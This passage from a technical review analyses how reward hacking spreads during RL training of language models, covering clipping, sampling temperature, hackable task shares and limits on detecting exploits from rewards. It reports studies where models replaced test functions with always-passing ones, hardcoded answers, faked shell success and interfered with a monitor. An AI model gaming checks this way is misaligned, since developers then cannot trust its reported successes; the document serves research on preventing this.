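DAPO's usual upper limit of 1.28 reduces this to about 25. Both figures are illustrative and assume that every batch contains the token. But a behavior that occurs in 0.1 percent of rollouts appears in only about 23 percent of batches of 256. If batches without the token leave its probability unchanged, the totals rise to about 50 and 37.

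Raising the upper clipping limit shortens a rare hack's climb by about a quarter. The reason to raise it is that it does the same for a genuine solution that depends on an unlikely token. The lower limit restricts how fast a token's probability can fall. At 0.8, the probability can drop from 50 to 0.1 percent in about 28 batches, which is somewhat faster than clipping lets it rise.

Clipping never limits the first update after sampling, so it has no effect when each batch gets only one update. On later updates, the limit applies to each token separately. If an exploit depends on two unlikely tokens, its probability can therefore rise by a factor of 1.44 per batch, and the climb takes about 17 batches instead of 34. Clipping also checks the ratio only for tokens in the sampled rollouts, so it doesn't limit how much an update can raise the probability of the same exploit on other prompts.

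In *Steering RL Training*, the exploit spread more slowly than clipping would have allowed. Going from 0.09 to 50 percent in 90 steps requires an average relative increase of about 7 percent per step, well below the clipping limit of 20 percent. Clipping could still have slowed the last few steps if growth accelerated as exploits became more common. On these figures, a tighter clip range would have made little difference during the long period when the exploit was rare.

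UK AISI's experiments offer weak evidence about the upper clip limit. In a second set of runs, the models learned about the exploits by training on roughly 70,000 artificial documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, rather than from their prompts. To get these models to hack, the researchers raised both the upper clip limit and the group size. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but both GPT-OSS models still didn't. Because the two settings changed together, it's unclear which one helped. A larger group would be expected to speed up the learning of a rare exploit on its own.

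### Finding an exploit and converging on it

The GPT-OSS models failed to learn hacking when they only had the documents, but they learned it when the prompt also described the exploits. The reward was the same in both cases. Without the description, the models probably sampled successful exploits so rarely that training had nothing to reinforce. Entropy and temperature settings that encourage unusual responses can help a model find its first successful exploits, then slow its convergence on a single behavior.

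Sampling temperature changes the probability of drawing each token. When the software chooses between two tokens, it divides their log-odds by the temperature. The table shows how often the software would sample an exploit that depends on one such choice.

| Exploit's probability in the model | Sampled at temperature 0.7 | Sampled at temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.0045% | 0.29% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 14% |
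| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 86% |

With 256 rollouts per step, the first exploit would take about four steps to appear at a temperature of 1, about 88 steps at 0.7 and one or two at 1.2. Once the exploit makes up more than half of the rollouts, a higher temperature instead makes it less common and keeps more alternatives in the batch. A measured starting rate is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling temperature.

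Higher temperatures may also favor short exploits over long solutions. For example, if a solution needs 300 correct tokens, each with a 99.9 percent probability against a single alternative at a temperature of 1, it succeeds about 74 percent of the time at that temperature and 39 percent at 1.2. The success rate of an exploit that needs only 10 such tokens drops from 99 to 97 percent. If genuine solutions become scarcer, a lone exploit is more likely to be the only pass in its group.

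Sampling software can also exclude unlikely tokens. Deng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. If an honest next token has a probability of 95 percent or more, the software never samples an alternative. An exploit with an average rate of 0.09 percent must therefore be much more likely in a few contexts than in the rest, or depend on a choice among many tokens. This could be one reason why starting rates measured for each problem predict onset better than a single average.

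An entropy bonus adds the entropy of the model's output, weighted by a coefficient α, to the objective. Entropy is greatest when all options are equally likely. In the two-outcome model with mean-centering and large groups, the push on the exploit's log-odds $\theta$ becomes

$$p(1-p)\,(\Delta-\alpha\theta)$$

For a rare exploit, $\theta$ is negative, so the entropy bonus adds to the push toward it. At an exploit rate of 0.09 percent, with an α of 0.01 and a reward gap of 1, the bonus increases the push by about 7 percent. Once the exploit rate passes 50 percent, $\theta$ is positive and the bonus opposes the exploit. The net push reaches zero at $\theta=\Delta/\alpha$, which always corresponds to an exploit rate above 50 percent. With the same reward gap, even an α of 0.5 would let the exploit rate reach 88 percent. The bonus speeds up a rare exploit slightly, and its main benefit comes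 later, when it preserves a few honest attempts that a corrected reward could reinforce.

In a language model, the entropy bonus acts on thousands of token choices and favors whichever kind of response can be written in more ways, so its effect on a particular exploit is hard to predict. UK AISI notes that MAI-Thinking-1 used a per-token entropy term, and that temperature and repetition penalties can shape behavior without appearing in the gradient. It considers them less likely than a KL penalty to push a model in a specific direction.

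The experiments on exploits leave these predictions largely untested. Deng and colleagues list a single temperature for all their runs. EleutherAI tried single-turn and multi-turn training, different mixtures of exploits and various hyperparameters, but had little success in producing hacking. A useful test would vary only the temperature or the entropy bonus and record when the first rewarded exploit appeared in each run and when exploits reached half of all rollouts.

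### Penalizing steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the gradient. This steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the parameters changes the score a lot. They argue that exploits often sit on such peaks. For example, a judge may give full marks to a wrong answer with one odd arrangement of brackets, and low marks to nearly the same answer without it.

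The method estimates how the gradient changes by computing it, shifting the parameters slightly in that direction and computing the gradient again on the same responses. In one mathematics experiment, this increased update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The researchers tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using GRPO without standard-deviation normalization. In one version, a small language model with access to the correct answer scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, a rule checked the answer and its format. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

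| | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularization, the models learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model's accuracy fell almost to zero. The KL penalty prevented most of that collapse, but when a reliable rule supplied the reward, the smaller model did worse with the penalty than without it. Gradient regularization gave the best result in every case. The smaller model's figures are averages over three seeds.

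The size of the gradient also rose when hacking began in the runs with a judge, so it might serve as a warning. For a rare exploit, though, the warning would probably come late, because the gradient in the two-outcome model peaks only when exploits make up half of all rollouts. With mean-centering, the regularizer's resistance to a rare exploit is also negligible, because it is proportional to the square of the gradient's size. Once exploits make up more than half of rollouts, the gradient shrinks again and the regularizer pushes toward the exploit.

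Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a flat but incorrect peak and even cause reward hacking, though they didn't observe this in their experiments. The LeetCode exploit may be such a peak, because a test function that checks nothing passes whatever the rest of the program does, and many small variations of it work equally well. The judge's preference for unusual brackets creates a much narrower peak. The GSM8K experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether gradient regularization would stop a model from replacing its tests.

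## How a small share of hackable tasks spreads an exploit

Every task in the LeetCode environment has the same flaw in its verifier, whereas ordinary training data mixes tasks from many sources, and only some are hackable. If 5 percent of the tasks are hackable, their share of the influence on training can be several times higher than 5 percent or close to zero. It depends on which other tasks still produce a gradient and on whether the same exploit works on many tasks.

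### How common hackable tasks are

The freeze at Anthropic in April 2026 gives a rough idea of how common hackable tasks are in production training. The company flagged over 10 percent of its environments, but not only for reward hacking, so the hackable share was probably lower. The figure is also a share of environments rather than tasks, and environments can differ greatly in how many tasks they contain. Anthropic reports that defective environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior, especially those that allow cheating or that a model can't solve without cheating.

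The share of hackable tasks varies widely across public coding benchmarks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an attack with one attempt per task succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE 1.1 and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. Language models judged whether the attacks had cheated. More attempts per task would probably reveal more hackable tasks.

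In one DeepSWE exploit, a program meant to encode and decode data kept its index in the memory of the running process, so it could decode data only in the process that had encoded it. Unlike a replacement test function, that trick is of little use on other tasks.

### Why hackable tasks can outweigh their number

If the model passes a prompt with probability $p$, Bay and Yearick give the chance of a uniform group, and so of no reward gradient, as

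$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

With 16 rollouts, the probability that all of them receive the same reward is close to zero at a pass rate of 50 percent, 2.8 percent at 20 percent, and 85 percent at 1 or 99 percent. Identical rewards make every advantage zero, so prompts that the model always solves or never solves contribute nothing to training.

Uniform groups are common. In *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40 percent to 69 percent as Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a smaller rise, from 53.6 to 61.8 percent, in a run with groups of eight.

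An exploit can keep a prompt active that would otherwise drop out. Suppose 5 percent of prompts are hackable, and the model never solves them honestly but cheats successfully in 20 percent of rollouts. Suppose also that 80 percent of the groups on all other prompts are uniform. With groups of 16, the hackable prompts supply this fraction of the mixed groups:

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-0.8^{16}-0.2^{16})}{0.05\,(1-0.8^{16}-0.2^{16})+0.95\times0.2}=\frac{0.0486}{0.2386}\approx 20\%$$

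Almost every hackable prompt produces a mixed group, compared with one in five other prompts. The next table repeats this illustrative calculation for other hack rates and for the shares of uniform groups that Tan and colleagues measured.

| Hack rate on hackable prompts | Hackable share of mixed groups, others 40% uniform | Others 69% uniform | Others 80% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
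| 1% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 8.7% | 12.8% |
| 20% | 7.9% | 14.2% | 20.4% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.8% |
| 99% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

While the exploit is rare, the hackable prompts have less influence than their number suggests, because every response fails in nearly all of their groups. If 80 percent of the other groups are uniform, the hack rate must reach about 1.4 percent before the hackable prompts supply more than 5 percent of the mixed groups. If 40 percent are uniform, it must reach about 5.6 percent. The multiplier therefore helps an exploit only after the hack rate passes this threshold, and it grows as the model masters the honest tasks. It disappears once the model uses the exploit in nearly every response to the hackable prompts.

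Under GRPO, some mixed groups produce stronger updates than others. In the 20 percent example, the hackable prompts would supply between 16 and 29 percent of the total update strength, depending on how evenly the other mixed groups split between passes and failures.

Dynamic sampling leaves the 20 percent unchanged, because it discards only groups with no reward gradient, but it puts more mixed groups into each update. An ordinary batch of 16 prompts would contain about 3.8 mixed groups, 0.8 of them from hackable prompts. Filling the batch with mixed groups would require generating about 67 groups, and 3.3 of the 16 kept would come from hackable prompts. Each update then reinforces the exploit on about four times as many prompts, although the number per generated rollout stays the same. Discarding uniform groups also removes any KL penalty on them, which would otherwise hold the model closer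 to the reference model on those prompts.

Filtering prompts by pass rate before training can have a similar effect. If the model passes a prompt in 20 percent of attempts, but only by cheating, the prompt looks like a hard but solvable problem.

### How reinforcement on one prompt changes another

All prompts share the model's parameters, so an update on one prompt also changes the responses to others. For response $y$ to prompt $x$ and response $y'$ to prompt $x'$, the size of the effect depends on the inner product of two gradients:

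$$K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

If $K$ is positive, reinforcing $y'$ on one prompt makes $y$ more likely on the other. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known result to add up these effects over all $N$ training prompts:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'}\mathrm{Cov}_{y'}\Big[r(x',y'),\,K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\Big]$$

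The covariance for a prompt is positive when the responses that earn reward on it are also the ones whose gradients align with $y$'s. The formula assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

The researchers tested the idea on a model small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. A two-layer network with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing among 100 two-digit strings. In every run, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem, so every problem was hackable. The main experiment varied only how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

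When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, the gradients for producing it on different problems had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with only 0.03 for correct answers. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.) Gradients partly cancel unless they point in similar directions. If 20 exploits and 80 genuine solutions had these similarities and all their gradients were the same length, the combined gradient of the exploits would be about 70 percent as long as that of the genuine solutions. An exploit that works on every problem can therefore have even more influence than its share of mixed groups suggests.

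Shared parameters can also suppress an exploit. Suppose a fraction $u$ of prompts accept it, the model produces it equally often on all prompts, and every prompt has pass rate $V$. With mean-centering, the exploit gets an advantage of $1-V$ where the verifier accepts it and $-V$ where the verifier rejects it. The average is

$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V$$

The exploit spreads only if the share of prompts where it works exceeds the pass rate. An exploit that spreads early in training can therefore decline as the pass rate rises.

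Li and colleagues found the predicted pattern with GRPO, using groups of eight and standard-deviation normalization. They measured the fraction of accepted responses that were wrong, averaged over problems. Training lowered this fraction by about 10 percentage points when each problem accepted a different wrong answer, but raised it by about 66 points when all problems accepted the same one. Training switched from suppressing wrong answers to amplifying them when 27 percent of problems accepted the same wrong answer.

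That figure depends on the setup. With plain gradient descent, the crossover came at 7 percent, and with Adam the direction of change also depended on the learning rate. In a related experiment, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, and the effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared, which is strong evidence that the shared parameters caused it.

A model seldom produces an exploit equally often on every prompt, so in the general formula $u$ is a share that weights each prompt by how often the model produces the exploit there and how well the gradients align. In the earlier example, 5 percent of prompts are hackable and the hack rate on them is 20 percent. If the overall pass rate is 40 percent and the gradients align equally well everywhere, the exploit gains if the model attempts it in less than about 1.6 percent of rollouts on the other prompts. With a pass rate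 of 10 percent, that limit rises to about 9.5 percent. A small share of hackable tasks can therefore sustain an exploit if the model mostly confines it to those tasks, or if it rarely passes the rest.

The calculation assumes the same pass rate on all prompts, but in practice the penalty for a failed exploit depends on how many other rollouts in its group pass. If none pass, all the advantages are zero and the exploit is not penalized. If the other fifteen in a group of 16 pass, its advantage is −3.87. Tasks far beyond the model's ability therefore do nothing to discourage the exploit, while easy tasks with sound verifiers discourage it strongly.

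Counting a verifier's errors is a poor way to tell which repairs matter most. In another experiment, Li and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 problems, one that was the same for every problem and one that differed from problem to problem. Removing either kind eliminated 64 errors. After training, accuracy was 98.7 percent when the verifier no longer accepted the shared answer and 90.9 percent when it no longer accepted the varying ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The verifier's reward stayed at 0.973 or higher in all these runs, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from the reward alone.

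### Which prompts spread hardcoding

Deng and colleagues estimated the influence between individual prompts from real training runs. SimHack, their simulator of hacking during training, gives each prompt two lists of numbers for each kind of behavior. A "sender" list $U$ describes how strongly reinforcing that behavior affects other prompts, and a "receiver" list $V$ describes how strongly the prompt responds. In simplified form, reinforcing an exploit on prompt $j$ shifts the log-odds of an exploit on prompt $i$ by an amount proportional to

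$$A_j\;\big(V_i\cdot U_j\big)$$

where $A_j$ is the exploit's normalized advantage. A large product of the two lists means that an exploit on $j$ readily carries over to $i$. The researchers fitted the lists to step-by-step records of training and ranked the prompts by how much cheating on each one raised cheating on the rest.

The reported examples come from the three highest-ranked prompts in the environment where a program could pass by matching the sample cases in the problem statement. For a grid-coloring problem, the program listed the answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for any other. For a problem about the fewest steps needed to produce some text, it returned zero for an input of 1 and otherwise returned the input. For a problem about joining strings in a loop, it reversed all the strings and joined them in a fixed order. The problems have little in common, but all three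 programs used hardcoding or a shortcut instead of a real solution.

This fits the idea that a general way of responding spreads more easily than a mistake tied to one problem. The ranking is indirect evidence, though, because each update combines 16 prompts and the simulator can only estimate which of them caused a later change. The most direct test would be to remove the top-ranked prompts and see whether hacking starts later.

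### Runs that vary the hackable share

Few experiments vary the hackable share directly, but Li and colleagues did so in their small network. They started from one model that gave a certain wrong answer about equally often on every problem, then changed only the number of problems where that answer was accepted. Training suppressed the answer when it was accepted on half of the problems. When it was accepted on all of them, a higher learning rate raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong by about 43 percentage points.

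In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task in which the model also returns the test file. They compared runs in which 100 percent of prompts were hackable with runs in which 50 percent were. Fine-tuning had raised the model's hack rate to 4.7 percent before these runs. When every prompt was hackable and no countermeasure was used, the model came to cheat in most rollouts, and two of three runs collapsed.

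In the second version, half of the prompts told the model that the grader would ignore any change to the tests. Models trained without countermeasures then learned the arithmetic task about as well as models trained with them. A model could cheat on every hackable prompt and still learn the task from the rest, so halving the share of hackable prompts preserved learning without necessarily preventing the exploit.

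That result depends on the model being able to tell the prompts apart. Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, to sort lists, again with half of the prompts hackable. In one version, the only difference was that unhackable lists began with their largest number. The model didn't learn to use this difference, so it attempted the exploit on all prompts and never learned to sort.

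The way GRPO computes advantages may explain why the model would stay stuck on the exploit. If the model attempts the exploit every time, all of its samples pass on hackable prompts and fail on unhackable ones. The rewards within each group are then identical, so the advantages are zero and training doesn't push the model to try sorting. The verifier is sound on half of the tasks, but that doesn't help if the model no longer produces any answers it could reward.

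Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, varied how often the verifier was flawed. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract long decimal numbers, and the flawed verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "python", models learned to write code with an invented output, and accuracy collapsed. Using a correct verifier on every tenth step slowed the collapse only slightly, but using one on every second step prevented it.

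Even when alternating verifiers preserved accuracy, the trigger behavior usually still spread to nearly all responses. Models learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so it did not lower their reward on the steps with a correct verifier. A replacement test function could spread in the same way if it accompanied a correct program.

The same researchers also found that a rare trigger could spread by association. They measured whether responses with a given three-token phrase had above-average advantages under a correct verifier. Rare phrases became more common if they tended to accompany correct answers and less common if they tended to accompany wrong ones. This resembles the leakage term of Moya and colleagues, in which learning the task also makes an exploit more likely.

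Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, reports a counterexample in which a verifier had many holes but no exploit took over. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others added about a hundred more per task. Zhang ran each version with five random seeds.

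The original tests rewarded many wrong programs, but their share didn't grow during training, even when training was extended to twice as many steps. On held-out tasks, the models trained with more tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher. Two other model families gave similar results, with the share of rewarded wrong programs flat in one and declining in the other. The models already made the same kinds of mistakes before training.

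These wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and each was specific to its task. In the largest category Zhang examined, all 55 were different. Reinforcing one bug does little to help a model with the next problem, unlike reinforcing a test function that accepts anything. Li and colleagues suggest this difference explains why some studies find amplification and others don't. They haven't measured it in full-size language models, and Zhang's models were small, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

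### From a learned exploit to new ones

Ward and colleagues' Countdown-Code models showed signs of two different behaviors, using one exploit on more prompts and finding a new exploit for an unfamiliar verifier. The researchers put two other sets of programming problems into the same two-file format and tested the models on them.

| Share of responses | HumanEval, before training | HumanEval, after | LeetCode, before training | LeetCode, after |
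|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the tests with ones that always pass | 0.5% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| Hardcode the expected answers | 0.8% | 2.7% | 8.8% | 31.2% |

The first row shows the familiar exploit on new problems. Hardcoding answers to visible tests is impossible in Countdown-Code, where each prompt has only one problem instance, so training never rewarded it. But the starting model already hardcoded some LeetCode answers, so training strengthened an existing habit. Khalifa and colleagues also found that cheating carried over from Countdown-Code to LeetCode, where three models cheated in 10 to 14 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

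How much the hacking carries over may depend on how closely a prompt resembles the training prompts on the surface. Ward and colleagues trained models with their own countermeasure and, before the final step that removes the hacking, tested them on five less familiar prompt formats. In four of them, the hack rate was within about two points of the starting model's.

In a more systematic test of new exploits, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then evaluated them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the verifier in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5 percent.

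These models learned from written examples, so the comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do. EleutherAI's reinforcement-learning runs used only Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In those runs, the gap between rewards from the flawed verifier and rewards from a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of this gap came from genuine solution attempts with bugs that weak tests missed.

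In 2026, another group of researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b with reinforcement learning on many different hackable coding environments. They did not teach the models about the exploits beforehand and used no KL penalty. Both models learned to cheat, although Kimi started with a lower hack rate and was harder to train. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment, which the researchers built to rule out memorized exploits, GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs shell commands with one that always reported success.

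Both models also cheated more in environments they had not trained on. In one, the model mostly cheated by computing the results before the timer started. The researchers had expected it to speed up its work by using more processors than it was allowed. In other environments, the models tried one exploit and gave up, or didn't look for the file that held the reward function. The researchers concluded that training had taught the models a collection of techniques and some inclination to use them, not a general drive to maximize reward.

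Because these environments also contained many different exploits, variety alone probably doesn't explain why EleutherAI's Qwen models were so slow to learn to hack. Model family seems to matter, although the newer runs also used larger models and introduced the environments in a planned order. Nearly all of the environments involved software engineering, and the models cheated much less on other kinds of tasks.

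It is less clear whether training on hackable tasks also changes how models behave outside them. The model Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments attacked outside systems in simulations, and UK AISI found misaligned behavior in some of its runs. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b scored close to zero on tests for behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The exception was that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, both before and after training. The experiments used different models and environments, and some taught the models about reward hacking in advance, so they don't show what causes the wider effect.

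## Why outcome rewards cannot separate a rare exploit from a rare genuine solution

The estimators, penalties and task mixtures compared so far change how fast an exploit spreads, but none of them affects only exploits. An advantage depends only on the rewards in a group or batch. An exploit and a genuine solution both pass the verifier, so they earn the same reward. Replacing one with the other therefore leaves every advantage unchanged.

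Suppose a model writes two groups of 16 programs for the LeetCode median problem. In each group, fifteen programs compile but fail, scoring 0.5, and the last one scores 3.5. That program computes the median in the first group, but in the second it returns zero and replaces the test function. In both groups, the passing program's advantage is 3.87 under GRPO, 2.81 under mean-centering and 3.00 under RLOO. SignBalance doesn't take into account how many rollouts passed, but it also gives both programs the same advantage.

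The two updates still differ in direction, because the advantage scales a gradient whose direction depends on the text the model sampled. One update makes the lines that find the median more likely, and the other makes the lines that disable the tests more likely.

Some training methods use more than the rewards, but the extra information doesn't help them separate exploits from genuine solutions. GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length, so each token of a short exploit gets more weight than each token of a long solution. A critic takes the text as input, but it learns to predict the same verifier's reward. Mroueh proved that GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the reference model, but success in that proof means a reward of 1, whether it came from an exploit or a genuine solution.

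### Why training needs the large weight

A developer could give less weight to every lone success, but on hard problems that success may be all there is to learn from. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows this with a task in which a model has to find a three-color passcode. When the passcode was green-blue-red, the model succeeded in 60 percent of attempts before training, and GRPO raised that to 100 percent within eight updates. When it was red-red-green, which the starting model was much less likely to try, even groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero.

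Ordinary problem sets have the same gap. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), standard GRPO solved only about 35 percent of the hard problems within 16 attempts, and many of the rest provided no reward gradient.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a theoretical case for an even larger weight. If $p$ is the probability of passing a prompt, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes $p$, while supervised learning would maximize $\log p$. The gradient of the logarithm is

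$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

so it emphasizes prompts that the model rarely passes. The proposed method, MaxRL, approximates this by dividing the mean-centered reward by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. In a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of 15 and each failure gets −1.

The larger weight helped in mathematics. After 1,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt, two Qwen3 models trained with MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. With a perfect verifier to select correct answers, they needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise finds that extra weight on hard prompts helps most when successes are rare.

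These experiments measured problem solving, not hacking. If the lone success is an exploit, MaxRL gives it nearly four times the advantage that GRPO does. The case for emphasizing rare successes assumes that a pass means the model did the task.

### Reasoning and guessing

That assumption already fails for lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues split the probability $p_q$ that a rollout passes into two parts:

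$$p_q=p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability that the model reaches the answer by reasoning, and $p_g$ is the probability that it passes in some other way when it doesn't.

On a question with four options, random guessing makes $p_g$ equal to 1/4, so a group of 16 guesses contains four correct answers on average. If only one answer in the group is correct, the group has done worse than chance, but GRPO still gives that answer the maximum advantage of 3.87. The share of successes that come from reasoning, $p_r/p_q$, is 17 percent if the model reasons its way to the answer in 5 percent of attempts, and 57 percent if it does so in 25 percent.

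A lone correct guess is the extreme case. With uniform guessing, only about 5 percent of groups have exactly one success, and the most common result is four successes, each with an advantage of 1.73. Lone correct guesses become more common when the model is heavily biased toward one of the wrong options.

Some open-ended math problems can be guessed too. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 problems from the MATH training set by the form of the answer and estimated how often a random answer of that form would be right. They counted 56 percent of the problems as guessable (the first five rows of the table).

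| Form of the answer | Share of problems | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 24.41% | 4.76% |
| Other integer from −100 to 100 | 22.99% | 0.50% |
| Simple fraction | 7.51% | 1.00% |
| Item from a short list | 0.62% | 20.00% |
| Percentage | 0.42% | 0.99% |
| Anything else | 44.05% | treated as 0 |

Averaged over all the problems, a random guess would be right about 1.5 percent of the time. Guessing common answers could work better. The ten most common answers cover 20.6 percent of the problems, so a group that included each of them once would contain a correct guess on about a fifth of the set.

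Wang and colleagues consider the large weight on a rare success desirable when the answer can be almost anything, because the success then reflects rare reasoning. A large space of possible answers does make lucky guesses less likely to succeed, but not every exploit. If a model replaces the test function, any program passes, however many answers are possible.

Some correct answers fall between a guess and a sound derivation because their reasoning is partly wrong. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had a language model check the reasoning behind correct answers from three models and found flaws in 20 to 40 percent of them. Such an answer is an exploit if the task was to derive the answer, but not if it was only to find it. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose but the flawed share stayed near 30 percent, which is consistent with a reward that is the same for sound and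 flawed derivations. Giving correct answers with flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers slowed the early gains but led to higher accuracy later.

### Three limits on what training can reveal

Moya and colleagues extend the argument from advantages to everything a training run produces. Their training record includes every prompt, response and reward, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients. As in their growth condition, they assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Only the verifier's rewards in this record bear on whether a response is correct.

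The proof compares two hypothetical training runs with the same verifier, starting model and random choices. The runs differ only in which accepted responses are actually correct. In the first step, both runs draw the same prompt, sample the same response and receive the same reward, so they make the same update. The models are therefore still identical at the next step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the two runs' training records never differ.

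Suppose two training runs produce the same record of rewards, but every accepted response is correct in one run and some are exploits in the other. A monitor that uses only this record will flag both runs equally often, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. More training data from the same verifier doesn't help.

Identifying the exploits is no easier for a developer who knows that they exist. Let $R$ be 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones, and let $c_1$ be one possible labeling, with 1 for correct. Reversing the label of every accepted response gives

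$$c_2=R-c_1$$

If the model produces both exploits and genuine solutions under the labeling $c_1$, it also produces both under $c_2$, which swaps the two labels. A monitor gives the same verdict on a response under either labeling, so the verdict is right under only one of them. For any accepted response, the monitor's chance of error is therefore at least one half under $c_1$ or $c_2$.

The last result is about selective control, which means making exploits less likely without making genuine solutions less likely. No rule based only on the record can guarantee selective control under both $c_1$ and $c_2$, because any update that makes exploits less likely under $c_1$ also makes genuine solutions less likely under $c_2$.

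Real verifiers sometimes reject correct work. The limits still hold without the assumption of no false rejections, because dropping it only allows more labelings, and the two in the proof remain possible.

The same reasoning covers regularization. A KL penalty depends on the model and the reference, which are identical under both labelings. Moya and colleagues show that it does limit how far the exploit probability can move. If training follows the exact gradient and starts from the reference model with acceptance rate $p_0$, the change is at most

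$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{2\beta}}$$

This bound is very loose. When $p_0$ is close to zero, guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points would take a β of about 50, far above the values in common recipes. A penalty can do harm if training has already made correct answers more likely than they were in the reference model, because pulling the model back toward the reference also brings back exploits. KL penalties did eliminate hacking in the LeetCode environment. That is consistent with this result, which rules out a guarantee for every labeling but still allows a penalty to work on a particular task.

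Many of those labelings are absurd. One counts a working median program as an exploit and an empty test function as the solution. Any programmer would reject it, but only because they know what the task was, and the reward doesn't contain that information.

### Text, repetition and rarity as clues

Exploits often look different from solutions in the response text, which the training record includes. A simple program could separate the LeetCode answers that define `run_tests()` from those that don't, but that difference alone doesn't establish which answers are cheating. In Countdown-Code, returning a test file is part of the assignment, and even in the LeetCode environment, some programs that replace the test function also solve the problem. For mathematics, Tan and colleagues note that a lucky guess and a rigorous derivation get the same advantage. To tell them apart, they give a judge model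 a reference solution along with the response.

Repetition across prompts is evidence of cheating only if genuine solutions vary more than exploits do. The same few lines can defeat the tests on every LeetCode problem, but a genuine skill can repeat too. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on 742 puzzles that each required a program to recognize a particular sequence of colors, and the model learned a strategy that solved the whole family. A filter that removed successes with a common method could have removed what the training was meant to teach. Exploits can also vary, as in Zhang's Python runs, where the wrong programs were specific to their tasks.

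There can be good reason to suspect a success on a problem that the model almost never solves. Suppose exploits make up 0.09 percent of rollouts on every problem. If 20 percent of rollouts are genuine solutions, fewer than one success in 200 is an exploit. If 0.1 percent are genuine solutions, almost half of the successes are exploits, and at 0.01 percent the share is 90 percent. But calculating this share requires separate rates for exploits and genuine solutions, and the reward gives only their sum.

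A developer who acted on that suspicion alone would have rejected genuine solutions in Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiments. The starting model solved none of the puzzles completely in 128 attempts, and GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers therefore began by rewarding the share of tests passed, then switched to pass or fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1 percent of programs passed every test. Then the rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. The replacement test function in the LeetCode runs also spread suddenly after a long wait.

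### A theorem that seems to prove the opposite

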